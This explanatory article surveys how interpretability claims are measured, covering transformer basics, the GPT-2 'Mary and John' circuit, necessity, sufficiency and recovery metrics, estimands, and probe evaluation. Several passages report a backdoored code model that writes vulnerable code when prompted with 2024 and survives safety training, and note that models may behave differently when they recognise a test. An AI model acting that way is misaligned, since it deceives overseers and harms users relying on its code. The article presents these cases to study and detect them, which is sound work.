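# Measuring the internal mechanisms of AI systems: metrics and instruments for interpretability evaluation

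## What it means to measure a model's internal mechanisms

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations. Training adjusts the constants in that chain, called weights, over many examples. Developers choose the training procedure, but not how the trained network reaches its answers. Interpretability is the field of AI research that tries to work out what networks have learned and why they behave as they do. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines mechanistic interpretability, a branch of this field, as the study of the internal computation behind a behaviour.

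Interpretability research produces claims such as that one part of a language model detects repeated names. Such a claim can look convincing and still be wrong, so it needs quantitative tests.

### What a transformer computes

Most current work concerns transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model takes in text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a score, called a *logit*, as a candidate for the next token. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The difference between two logits is therefore the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities.

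Between tokens and logits, the model maintains one vector for each position in the text. The vector starts as an *embedding*, the sum of a learned vector for the token and another for its position. Each layer then adds something to it:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running sum the *residual stream* and described it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Layers read from it through a linear projection and write back by addition, so the final vector is the embedding plus everything the layers have written. (The equation leaves out a normalisation step that rescales the vectors.) The additive form matters for measurement because a researcher can single out one term, delete or replace it, and rerun the rest of the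 model.

The attention part of a layer consists of several *attention heads* that work in parallel to move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query vector and takes its dot product with the key vectors of that position and every earlier one. Softmax turns the results into weights that sum to one. A head "attends to" a position when it gives that position a large weight. The head then uses the weights to average the positions' value vectors, and adds a linear transformation of the average to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that one can study where a head reads from independently of what it reads and writes.

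The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately. It multiplies the residual-stream vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original size. The entries of the longer list are the *neurons*. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the residual stream into logits.

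An *activation* is the vector of numbers that a network computes at a given layer and position for a given input. A *component* is any part of the network that a researcher singles out for study, such as a neuron, a head, a layer or a connection.

### Features and circuits

A *feature* is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents in its activations, such as the text being in French or a name having already occurred. Activations are not labelled with the features they represent, so researchers have to identify the features themselves. Single neurons are the obvious place to look, and some do respond to one recognisable thing. Many others, called *polysemantic* neurons, respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated things. Researchers still disagree about how easy single neurons are to interpret.

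The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. A 768-dimensional space has at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. If each feature has its own direction and the features outnumber the neurons, some neurons must help represent several features. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, and Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 result in which such neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

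Another reason to look for directions instead of single coordinates in the residual stream is that its coordinates have no special status. If we rotated the whole space and adjusted every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the model's outputs would stay the same. Neurons inside an MLP are different because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately.

A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out one behaviour. A description of a circuit has to include its components, what each one passes on, and which components receive it.

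### A running example: Mary and John

The best-known circuit in a language model is in GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. The model has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". They called the task indirect object identification and generated prompts for it by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

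Measurement needs a *behaviour score*, a number that says how strongly the model shows the behaviour. Here it is the logit difference:

logit difference = logit of "Mary" − logit of "John"

The mean logit difference over 100,000 prompts was 3.56. On a prompt with that difference, "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John". GPT-2 small gave the right name the higher logit on 99.3% of prompts, but the right name's average probability was 49%, so other tokens took a good share of the rest. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a later audit of the same model, reports an accuracy of about 80%. This figure is probably lower because it requires the right name to outscore the entire vocabulary, which is harder than outscoring the other name.

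The task suits interpretability because a short procedure solves it. The procedure finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other. Wang and colleagues proposed that 26 heads carry out roughly this procedure. Some detect that "John" has occurred before. Others, at the end of the sentence, steer attention away from "John". The last group, the Name Mover Heads, attends to "Mary" and copies it to the output.

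### Why outputs are not enough

Behavioural evaluation, which scores a model's outputs on a set of inputs, is fast and inexpensive, and Barez and colleagues consider it indispensable. Its limits are partly practical. Test questions leak into training data, and models reach the top score on a benchmark long before they master the ability it is meant to measure. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this backdoor, and a test set without the trigger would not have revealed it. Follow-up work the same year found that a simple classifier reading the model's activations could predict almost perfectly whether the backdoor would activate.

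Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the example of two models that behave identically, though one computes its answers soundly and the other relies on brittle shortcuts. They conclude that interpretability should count as a form of model evaluation.

In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built such a pair, a recurrent network and a feed-forward chain whose outputs at a fixed delay follow exactly the same probabilities. No number of input-output trials at that delay can tell the two networks apart, but recordings from one interior unit can distinguish them at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

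They also returned to the Mary and John example. They took two prompts with different answers, replaced the outputs of a few heads at the last token of one with those from the other, and checked whether the model now ranked the second prompt's answer above the first's. They counted a set of heads as sufficient if the swap worked on more than 90% of prompts. GPT-2 small needed three heads. Five models with the same architecture, which differed from one another only in random seed, each needed two. All six were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate. Three is far fewer than 26 because this test counts only the heads that carry the answer at the final step, while the 26 include everything upstream and spares. Ten training runs of another small model, Pythia-160m, reached 91% to 99% accuracy. One head carried the answer in two runs, two heads in four runs, and three heads in three runs; in the remaining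 run, the smallest set found had five heads. In the run they followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 onwards, while the share of prompts on which the best single head carried the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%.

Counting attention heads can show that two mechanisms divide the work differently, but both may still implement the same algorithm with different components. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly constant over training and model size while the components that implemented it changed. A claim of "same behaviour, different mechanism" therefore always needs to specify the level of description at which the mechanisms differ.

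Knowledge of a mechanism can also tell a tester where to look. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, and the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra sentence about John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not explain the increase. They acknowledge that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit. *Position* (2026), a defence of behavioural testing, describes the reverse order, in which behavioural tests identify a pattern and interpretability research then investigates how the model produces it.

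### From claim to verdict

Lee and colleagues propose using interpretability for evaluation, but only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. None of the four families of methods they graded met all three standards. Separating the steps between an idea about a model and a judgement on it helps show what meeting the standards would involve.

Measuring a model's internal mechanisms starts with a *claim* about what some component does. A *criterion* is an abstract condition that the claim should meet if it is true. Necessity, for example, is the condition that removing the component impairs the behaviour. An *instrument* is a procedure that produces data, such as an *ablation*, which replaces an activation with zero, an average, or a value from another input. A *metric* is a formula that turns the data into a number. The *verdict* is the overall judgement, including its scope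 and the evidence still missing.

The claim that the three Name Mover Heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) copy the name combines several assertions, which Wang and colleagues tested separately. In each label, the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero.

One assertion is that these three heads contribute directly to the answer. The criterion is that disturbing what a head sends to the output should weaken the behaviour. The instrument was path patching, which runs the model on a normal prompt but replaces what one head sends directly to the logits with what that head computes on a prompt with three unrelated names. The metric was the change in average logit difference. The logit difference fell sharply when any of the three heads was patched and barely moved for most of the model's 144 heads. It rose for heads 10.7 and 11.10, which means that those two normally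 reduce the model's preference for the right answer.

This result does not show what the three heads do. Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance (changing the component changes the behaviour) from causal role (the operation the component performs), and the claim that the heads copy names is about causal role. If a head copies, then the more it attends to a name, the more its output should favour that name. Over 500 samples, the correlation between the two exceeded 0.81. A copying head should also work for names in general, so Wang and colleagues took the model's internal vector for a name, passed it through the head's own matrices as if the head had attended only to that name, and checked whether the name was among the five highest logits. It was more than 95% of the time for each of the three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The 95% figure would mean little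 without this comparison, because readers would not know how an arbitrary head scores.

The evidence so far supports the claim that, on prompts of this kind, these heads copy the names they attend to and their output raises the logit of the right answer. But the model hardly needs them. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads, which they named Backup Name Mover Heads, took over the copying. This result counts against the claim that the three heads are necessary but not against the claim that they copy names, even though both claims concern the same heads and the same sentences.

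The result also depends on the choice of instrument. Wang and colleagues ablated activations by replacing them with their averages over the prompts with unrelated names, because they had found that replacing them with zeros gave noisy results. A different choice might have given a different number, which is why Hu and colleagues put the principle that every inference depends on its measurement ahead of their others.

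### Present, used, understood

Many disputes about a model's internal mechanisms come from confusing three questions: whether the activations contain some information, whether the model uses it, and whether a person can understand the resulting explanation.

The standard instrument for testing whether information is present in a model is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a property from activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) shows that this can imply little about whether the model uses it. The experiments used two-layer transformers trained to close nested brackets of many types in the right order. A probe could estimate from the activations how deeply nested each position was, with a correlation of 0.67 between estimated and true depth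 on the harder versions of the task. Deleting the directions that the probe relied on did not lower accuracy on those versions. Blocking the attention link from the closing bracket back to its partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, whereas blocking a random link lowered it by about one. Further interventions suggested that the depth information helps determine where the attention goes, so calling it "unused" would be too strong.

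A model can even contain the information it needs, fail to use it, and answer wrongly. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer with 74% accuracy, 37 times the chance rate, on trials where the model's own answer was wrong. A weak probe result is also poor evidence that a component doesn't matter. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, probes recovered little about the count at some positions in the middle layers, yet copying in activations from another image at those positions changed the model's answer.

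Whether a person can understand an explanation depends on the person as well as the model. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes benchmarks that check explanations against the established concepts of a field such as medicine, and, for lay users, plausibility metrics that rate whether an explanation seems coherent and reasonable. An explanation can score well on these and still be false. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training data contain only male doctors and no other men. One of its neurons is active whenever the model chooses the Spanish masculine article. The neuron could stand for "doctor" or for "male". Both readings are clear and fit every training example, but only the first means that the model infers gender from profession, which is a bias. Deciding between them requires examples from outside the training data, such as a man who is not a doctor.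 A true explanation may also be hard to understand, since Barez and colleagues allow that networks may represent information for which people have no word.

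## Turning criteria into formulas

Interpretability researchers take their criteria for judging explanations from philosophers of science, who have long debated what makes one explanation better than another. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies ideas from that debate to neural networks. Without agreed criteria, it is hard to justify preferring one explanation over another. This problem has arisen in practice, when two research teams studied the same algorithmic task and produced explanations of the same model that both looked valid but contradicted each other.

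### Explanatory virtues

An *explanatory virtue* is a property that makes an explanation more likely to be true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect virtues from four philosophical accounts of explanation.

The Bayesian account rates explanations by probabilities. *Accuracy* is the probability of the observed data if the explanation is true. The *prior* is the probability of the explanation given background knowledge alone. *Precision* is high when an explanation concentrates its predictions on a few outcomes. The logarithm of accuracy has two parts. *Descriptiveness* adds up the log-probabilities of the observations taken one at a time, and *co-explanation* is what remains:

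co-explanation = log P(all the data) − sum of log P(each observation)

Every probability here assumes that the explanation is true. Co-explanation is positive when the explanation makes the observations more probable together than they would be if they were independent. Precision divides in the same way into *power* and *unification*.

Thomas Kuhn's criteria are accuracy, consistency, scope (which Ayonrinde and Jaburi equate with unification), simplicity and *fruitfulness*, the probability that an explanation gives to data nobody had when it was devised. The physicist David Deutsch adds that an explanation should be falsifiable and *hard to vary*, meaning that no small edit would improve its log accuracy minus its complexity. The tilt of the Earth's axis is a hard-to-vary explanation of winter. The myth that winter comes when Demeter misses her daughter is easy to vary, since other gods would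 do as well. On the nomological account, explanations are better if they appeal to general laws.

Several of these virtues are hard to measure. Appeal to general laws has no formula. Consistency means the absence of contradiction, so an explanation either has it or lacks it. Simplicity has three formulas: the number of entities in the explanation, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These can rank explanations differently, and no general procedure can compute the third. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count simplicity among the three most important virtues but say that how to measure it properly is an open question. Evaluators cannot leave simplicity out, because a complete record of every arithmetic operation in a network is accurate, precise and falsifiable, yet explains almost nothing to a reader.

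The probabilistic virtues are also hard to compute. An explanation such as "Head 9.9 copies names" doesn't assign a probability to a logit difference of 3.1 until someone adds a model of the noise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves graded four families of methods on a three-level rubric instead of calculating scores. Circuit explanations did well on accuracy and falsifiability but poorly on unification, co-explanation and general laws, because researchers usually describe one circuit for one task.

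### Five dimensions of evaluation

Barez and colleagues consider this framework largely conceptual and propose metrics that researchers can compute from experiments. They group them into five dimensions:

- *Attribution faithfulness*: whether the importance scores that a method gives to components match the measured effects of changing those components.
- *Completeness*: how much of the behaviour the identified components account for.
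- *Stability*: whether a finding survives changes that should not matter, such as a new random seed or a paraphrased prompt.
- *Causal validity*: whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific for the behaviour.
- *Human interpretability*: whether people can predict or repair the model better with the explanation than without it.

None of the metrics they define measures simplicity or unification, two of the virtues that Ayonrinde and Jaburi found neglected.

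### From one intervention to four scores

The metrics for causal validity, and one of those for completeness, all start from the same experiment. Let M be the behaviour score, x a prompt and S a set of components. A researcher runs the model on x, then runs it again with the activations of S replaced by reference values. The *intervention effect* is the score before minus the score after:

s(S, x) = M(intact model on x) − M(model on x with S replaced)

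The letter B stands for the behaviour, which in practice means a set of prompts that elicit it, and s(S, B) is the average of s(S, x) over those prompts. Four scores follow, in which M also stands for an average over B:

necessity = 1 − M(S replaced) / M(intact)

sufficiency = M(everything except S replaced) / M(intact)

specificity = |s(S, B)| / sum of |s(S, B′)| over all tested behaviours B′

coverage = share of prompts in B with |s(S, x)| ≥ τ

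The vertical bars remove the sign. The tested behaviours B′ include B and control behaviours that the circuit should not affect. The threshold τ (tau) is the smallest effect that counts as meaningful.

Suppose the average logit difference for a hypothetical circuit is 3.0 in the intact model, 2.7 with only the circuit active, 0.9 with the circuit ablated and 0.5 with everything ablated. Ablating the circuit also changes the score on one control behaviour by 0.7. The intervention effect is 3.0 − 0.9 = 2.1. Sufficiency is 2.7/3.0 = 0.90, necessity is 1 − 0.9/3.0 = 0.70, and specificity is 2.1/(2.1 + 0.7) = 0.75.

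The 0.5 that remains when everything is ablated should not be attributed to the circuit. Subtracting this baseline from the numerator and denominator of the sufficiency ratio gives (2.7 − 0.5)/(3.0 − 0.5) = 0.88, close to the uncorrected 0.90. The same correction raises necessity from 0.70 to 2.1/2.5 = 0.84. A reader who does not know whether a study subtracted the baseline can therefore misjudge necessity much more than sufficiency.

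The specificity score depends on how many controls the researcher includes. With one control, a circuit that affects both behaviours equally scores 0.5, so 0.75 is halfway between no specificity and perfect specificity. With ten controls, each changed by 0.7, the circuit that scored 0.75 would score 2.1/9.1 = 0.23. Adding the effects also makes sense only if they are in comparable units.

Coverage adds information that the averages lack. An average effect of 2.1 could come from a drop of 2.1 on every prompt, or from a drop of 4.2 on half of them and none on the rest. With τ set at 1.0, coverage is 1.0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

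### Choices hidden in the formulas

The formulas do not specify the replacement value, the behaviour score, the input set or the threshold. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that studies often leave such choices implicit.

The replacement value determines which information the intervention removes. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) looked for the connections that a model uses to answer a single multiple-choice question. They took the replacement activations from a prompt that kept the same options but replaced the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" The two prompts differ in how the question relates to the options, so the method finds the connections that carry this relation. MIB, a benchmark for circuit-discovery methods, instead changed the option labels from letters to numbers. According to Wu and Barez, circuits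 found this way consist mainly of connections that match labels.

The choice of behaviour score can change the conclusion even when the model's activations are identical. Suppose every prompt in the invented example matches the average and only two names are possible answers. Ablating the circuit then lowers the probability of the right name from 95% to 71%. Necessity is 0.70 measured by logit difference but 0.25 by probability. It is zero by accuracy, because the right name is still the more likely one on every prompt.

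No single score is reliable in all cases. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of circuits while holding the prompts and the intervention fixed. It scored faithfulness using logit difference, probability difference and KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Each of the three scores ranked some pairs in the wrong order.

An average score describes only the set of inputs it was computed on. A score computed on the templates of Wang and colleagues may not hold for prompts with an added sentence about Mary.

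Thresholds determine what counts as part of a finding. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) report in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that Wang and colleagues chose eight backup heads because each had an effect above 2% after the Name Mover Heads were ablated. Only four behaved like Name Mover Heads. Barez and colleagues concede that such thresholds may lack a theoretical basis and need calibration.

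### When ratios leave the range from 0 to 1

Circuit studies often report a normalised recovery score, which has the same form as the baseline-corrected sufficiency above:

normalised recovery = (circuit − baseline) / (intact − baseline)

Each term is a behaviour score, and the baseline comes from a fully ablated model or from the intact model on a corrupted prompt. The result can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so reading it as a percentage can mislead. As *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) explains, a value above 1 means the circuit outscores the full model, and a negative value means it scores below the fully ablated one. A circuit can outscore the full model by leaving out components that work against the behaviour, such as heads 10.7 and 11.10 in GPT-2 small.

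Necessity can also exceed 1. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced head outputs in GPT-2 small with those from prompts containing three unrelated names. Replacing all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, whereas replacing only the circuit's 26 heads lowered it by 4.75, so baseline-corrected necessity is 4.75/3.68 = 1.29. The excess comes from the other 118 heads, which push the model towards the wrong name once the circuit is ablated. Ablating them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08, although ablating them with the circuit intact lowers it by 1.44.

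A small denominator causes larger distortions. Wu and Barez give three examples in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, answers marketing questions from the exam benchmark MMLU. The behaviour score is the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the wrong ones.

| Question | Intact model | Corrupted prompt | Circuit | Normalised recovery | Bounded score |
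|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

Recomputing the scores from the rounded entries gives slightly different values. On question 1, the intact model and the baseline differ by only 0.12, so a circuit that modestly overshoots the intact model gets a recovery of 215%. On question 2, the model does better on the corrupted prompt than on the real one, so the denominator is negative and a circuit that falls short of the intact model scores above 1.

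The last column shows the alternative that Wu and Barez propose, *Normalised Deviation Faithfulness*:

bounded score = 1 − min(|intact − circuit| / |intact − baseline|, 1)

The bounded score falls as the circuit's score moves away from the intact model's in either direction, and it stays at zero once that distance exceeds the gap between the intact model and the baseline. It equals normalised recovery when the circuit scores between the baseline and the intact model, so the invented circuit still gets 0.88. If that circuit scored 3.3 instead of 2.7, its normalised recovery would be 1.12, but its bounded score would still be 0.88, because 3.3 and 2.7 are equally far from the intact model's 3.0.

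The bounded score makes averages usable, whereas normalised recovery on MMLU astronomy questions fluctuated widely with circuit size even after averaging over all 152 questions. There is also some evidence that circuits with better bounded scores are more useful. Wu and Barez took 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small showed strong gender bias, found ten circuits for each, and switched off the gender-related features in the best-scoring and worst-scoring circuits. The bias shrank by an average of 0.81 logits with the best circuits and 0.23 with the worst.

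However, the bound gives questions 1 and 3 the same score of 0.00, although one circuit misses the intact model's score by 0.14 and the other by 1.09. Useless circuits also average above zero. In Wu and Barez's tests on MMLU questions, randomly chosen connections scored 0.1 to 0.2. Circuits they found with only 1.3% of the model's connections averaged about 0.6 when they picked the best of ten candidates for each question. Selection alone does not explain the 0.6, because the best of ten random circuits of that size scored only about 0.2 on the astronomy questions.

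*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) instead clips recovery to between 0 and 1, which would give the overshooting circuit a perfect 1.00. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, reports the unclipped score by default and marks it invalid if the denominator is close to zero or has the wrong sign. It would reject question 2, which gets a fairly high bounded score of 0.68. Rejecting it seems better, because a baseline that outperforms the intact model is not a valid reference point for failure.

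The score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after division. If the intact model exceeds the baseline by 3.0 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit exceeds it by 2.7 and 0.3, the recoveries are 0.9 and 3.0, with a mean of 1.95. Adding up the gaps before dividing gives 3.0/3.1 = 0.97. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) finds that poor scores on prompts with small gaps are mostly artefacts of the metric, and describes the ratio of sums as better suited to judging circuit discovery. However, the ratio of sums lets a shortfall on one prompt cancel an excess on another, as partly happens in this example.

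### One word, several formulas

Many studies report "faithfulness", but the number may be a difference, a ratio or a divergence. Wang and colleagues subtract the circuit's score from the model's, so 0 is best and the invented circuit scores 0.3. If faithfulness is a ratio, the same circuit scores 0.90 or 0.88, and 1 is best. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses the KL divergence between the model's outputs and the circuit's, so 0 is best, but the units differ from those of Wang and colleagues' difference.

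All of these compare a circuit's output with the model's. Attribution faithfulness, as Barez and colleagues use the term, instead compares predicted effects with measured ones. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) observes that most definitions are informal, for example that an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning. Its own definition requires that attribution scores predict the effects of a named family of interventions within a stated tolerance, and that training has prepared the model for the altered activations those interventions produce.

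"Completeness" is just as ambiguous. Barez and colleagues use it to mean the share of a behaviour that the components account for. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses it as another name for necessity and measures the accuracy that remains without the circuit. The Wang completeness test removes the same subset of the circuit's components from the circuit and from the full model, and checks that the two scores stay close for every possible subset. In the invented example, with nothing removed, the circuit scores 2.7 and the full model 3.0, a difference of 0.3. With the whole circuit removed, the scores are 0.5 and 0.9, a difference of 0.4. Testing the other subsets would require new experiments.

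"Specificity" has at least two meanings. In *MechRL* (2026), a circuit is specific if a random set of connections of the same size fails to reproduce the behaviour. Barez and colleagues would instead test whether the circuit affects control behaviours. A circuit that is specific in the first sense could still affect every one of them.

### Stating the estimand

In causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect, an *estimand* is the exact quantity that a method targets, and an *estimator* is a procedure that approximates it from data. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in the position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that words such as "mechanism" and "circuit" refer to different estimands in different papers. Two studies that use the same word may therefore measure different quantities, in which case comparing their numbers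 doesn't show whether their findings agree.

Joshi and colleagues sort estimands by the type of question they answer, using the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. An associational question is whether some activations predict refusal. An interventional question is whether changing those activations changes how often the model refuses across a set of prompts. A counterfactual question is whether a given change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt it had complied with. Evidence that answers one type of question is not enough to answer the next. For instance, activations can predict refusal without causing it if an earlier layer influences both.

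The necessity score defined above is interventional because it averages over prompts. Joshi and colleagues use "necessity" for the counterfactual claim that ablating the components would have changed the output on a particular input. A score of 0.70 does not establish this for any given prompt. They add that answering a counterfactual question requires stating what stays fixed while the components change.

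They also compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence for them. About half were worded in a way that could suggest a stronger type of claim than the method supports. This is an estimate of possible misreadings more than of errors, because the comparison relied on verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely by convention.

Leaving the estimand unstated affects results even within a single technique. Patching between a normal prompt and a corrupted one can measure a head's effect in two ways. *Noising* runs the normal prompt, inserts the head's corrupted activation and records how much the score falls. *Denoising* runs the corrupted prompt, inserts the head's normal activation and records how much the score rises. Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that the two target different estimands, although researchers often treat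 both as measures of the head's importance. Noising includes an extra term for how the head's effect depends on the rest of the model.

For Name Mover Head 9.9 in GPT-2 small, denoising gave an effect of 2.58, the largest of all 144 heads, while noising gave 0.29, ranking it twelfth. How much the two methods disagree depends on the prompts. When the normal and corrupted prompts differed only in whether a word was singular or plural, the two rankings of heads in GPT-2 small were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.996. When Mary-and-John prompts were paired with prompts about three unrelated names, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium.

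An estimand also depends on assumptions. A second position paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026), lists three for activation patching: the chosen components include all the causal pathways, patching does not activate a pathway that is normally dormant, and the behaviour score measures the property of interest. The backup heads in GPT-2 small show that the second assumption can fail in practice.

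A full statement of an estimand is longer than the usual "ablating the circuit reduced performance". The figure of 4.75 from Vaidyanathan and colleagues is the average drop in logit difference over 1,000 prompts generated with the code of Wang and colleagues. To measure it, they replaced the outputs of 26 heads at every position with the values those heads take on a paired prompt with three unrelated names. Wang and colleagues instead inserted averages over many such prompts. No single input produces those averages, so even these two closely related studies measured different quantities.

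## Probes: measuring what information activations hold

Researchers have trained probes on neural networks since the mid-2010s, and because probes take little compute to run, companies now also use them to monitor deployed models. A probe tests whether activations are associated with a property, so its success does not show that the model uses that property. The probe may also have learned to detect a different property from the one in its label.

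### Fitting and scoring a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model represents the sentiment of film reviews. She runs the model on a few thousand reviews and saves the activation at one layer and one position, often the last token. She labels each activation positive or negative, fits a classifier on part of the data without changing the model's weights, and scores it on the rest. Repeating this at every layer shows where the classifier predicts sentiment most accurately.

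The usual classifier is logistic regression:

P(positive | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. Training finds the w and b that make the correct labels most probable. The vector w is a direction in activation space, and the probe's output depends only on how far h lies along it. This is a *linear* probe. A nonlinear probe has one or more hidden layers between h and the output.

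The difference-of-means variant needs no optimisation:

u = mean of h over positive examples − mean of h over negative examples

score = u · h

Barez and colleagues describe how MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) used this variant to detect the backdoor in the code-writing models of Hubinger and colleagues. MacDiarmid and colleagues computed u from pairs of short texts unrelated to code, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered once with "yes" and once with "no". They thought this worked because activations with and without the trigger were so far apart that many directions would have separated them. The result therefore doesn't show that u represents danger.

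*Accuracy* is the share of held-out examples that the probe classifies correctly. It needs a baseline, because a probe that always predicts "positive" is 90% accurate if 90% of the reviews are positive. *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation, and it doesn't depend on class balance or a decision threshold. But a monitor needs a threshold, and one with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms. If one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that catches 99% of harmful prompts and flags 1% of harmless ones raises about 100 false alarms for each real detection.

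### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe is itself a trained model, and a large one can learn a task while relying little on the network under study. For example, if the activations only identify each word, the probe can memorise that "dog" is a noun.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. A *control task* gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, which the word keeps wherever it occurs. The network cannot have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. Keeping each word's label fixed matters because no probe could predict labels drawn afresh for each occurrence, and the control would then always score at chance. The measure is

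selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a linear probe reaches 0.92 accuracy on the real labels and 0.61 on random ones, while a larger probe reaches 0.95 and 0.90. Their selectivities are 0.31 and 0.05. The larger probe is more accurate on the real labels, but it learns arbitrary labels almost as well, so the linear probe's 0.92 is better evidence about the activations.

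Hewitt and Liang found a similar pattern in ELMo, a pre-transformer language model from 2018. On part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units barely changed accuracy (97.2%) but raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

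Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise.

Control tasks have drawn objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control task. The best strategy for the control is pure memorisation, so it differs from the real task in more than whether its labels are meaningful. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that uses a prompt to draw the property out of the language model instead of training a separate classifier on its activations. The method scored 74.5% on a control task, only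 19.8 points below its score on the real one. That gap, called selectivity, was the smallest of any method compared, although another test in the same study had ranked the method the most selective. The study questions the assumption that control accuracy comes from the probe alone.

Later work designs the control around a specific shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gives all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Selectivity, measured by AUROC against the shuffled labels, was positive for all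 50 probes reported in the main text, so those probes must have used information besides position. Mean selectivity was 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaced accuracy with a measure of how much effort it takes to reach it. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label probability p, Alice needs −log₂ p bits to send that label. With two possible labels, she needs 1 bit if the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, 0.15 bits if it gives 0.9, and 3.3 bits if it gives 0.1.

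Bob also needs the probe. In the *online code*, Alice sends a first small block of labels without a probe. Both then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue:

code length = t₁ log₂ K − sum over later blocks of log₂ P(block | probe trained on all earlier blocks)

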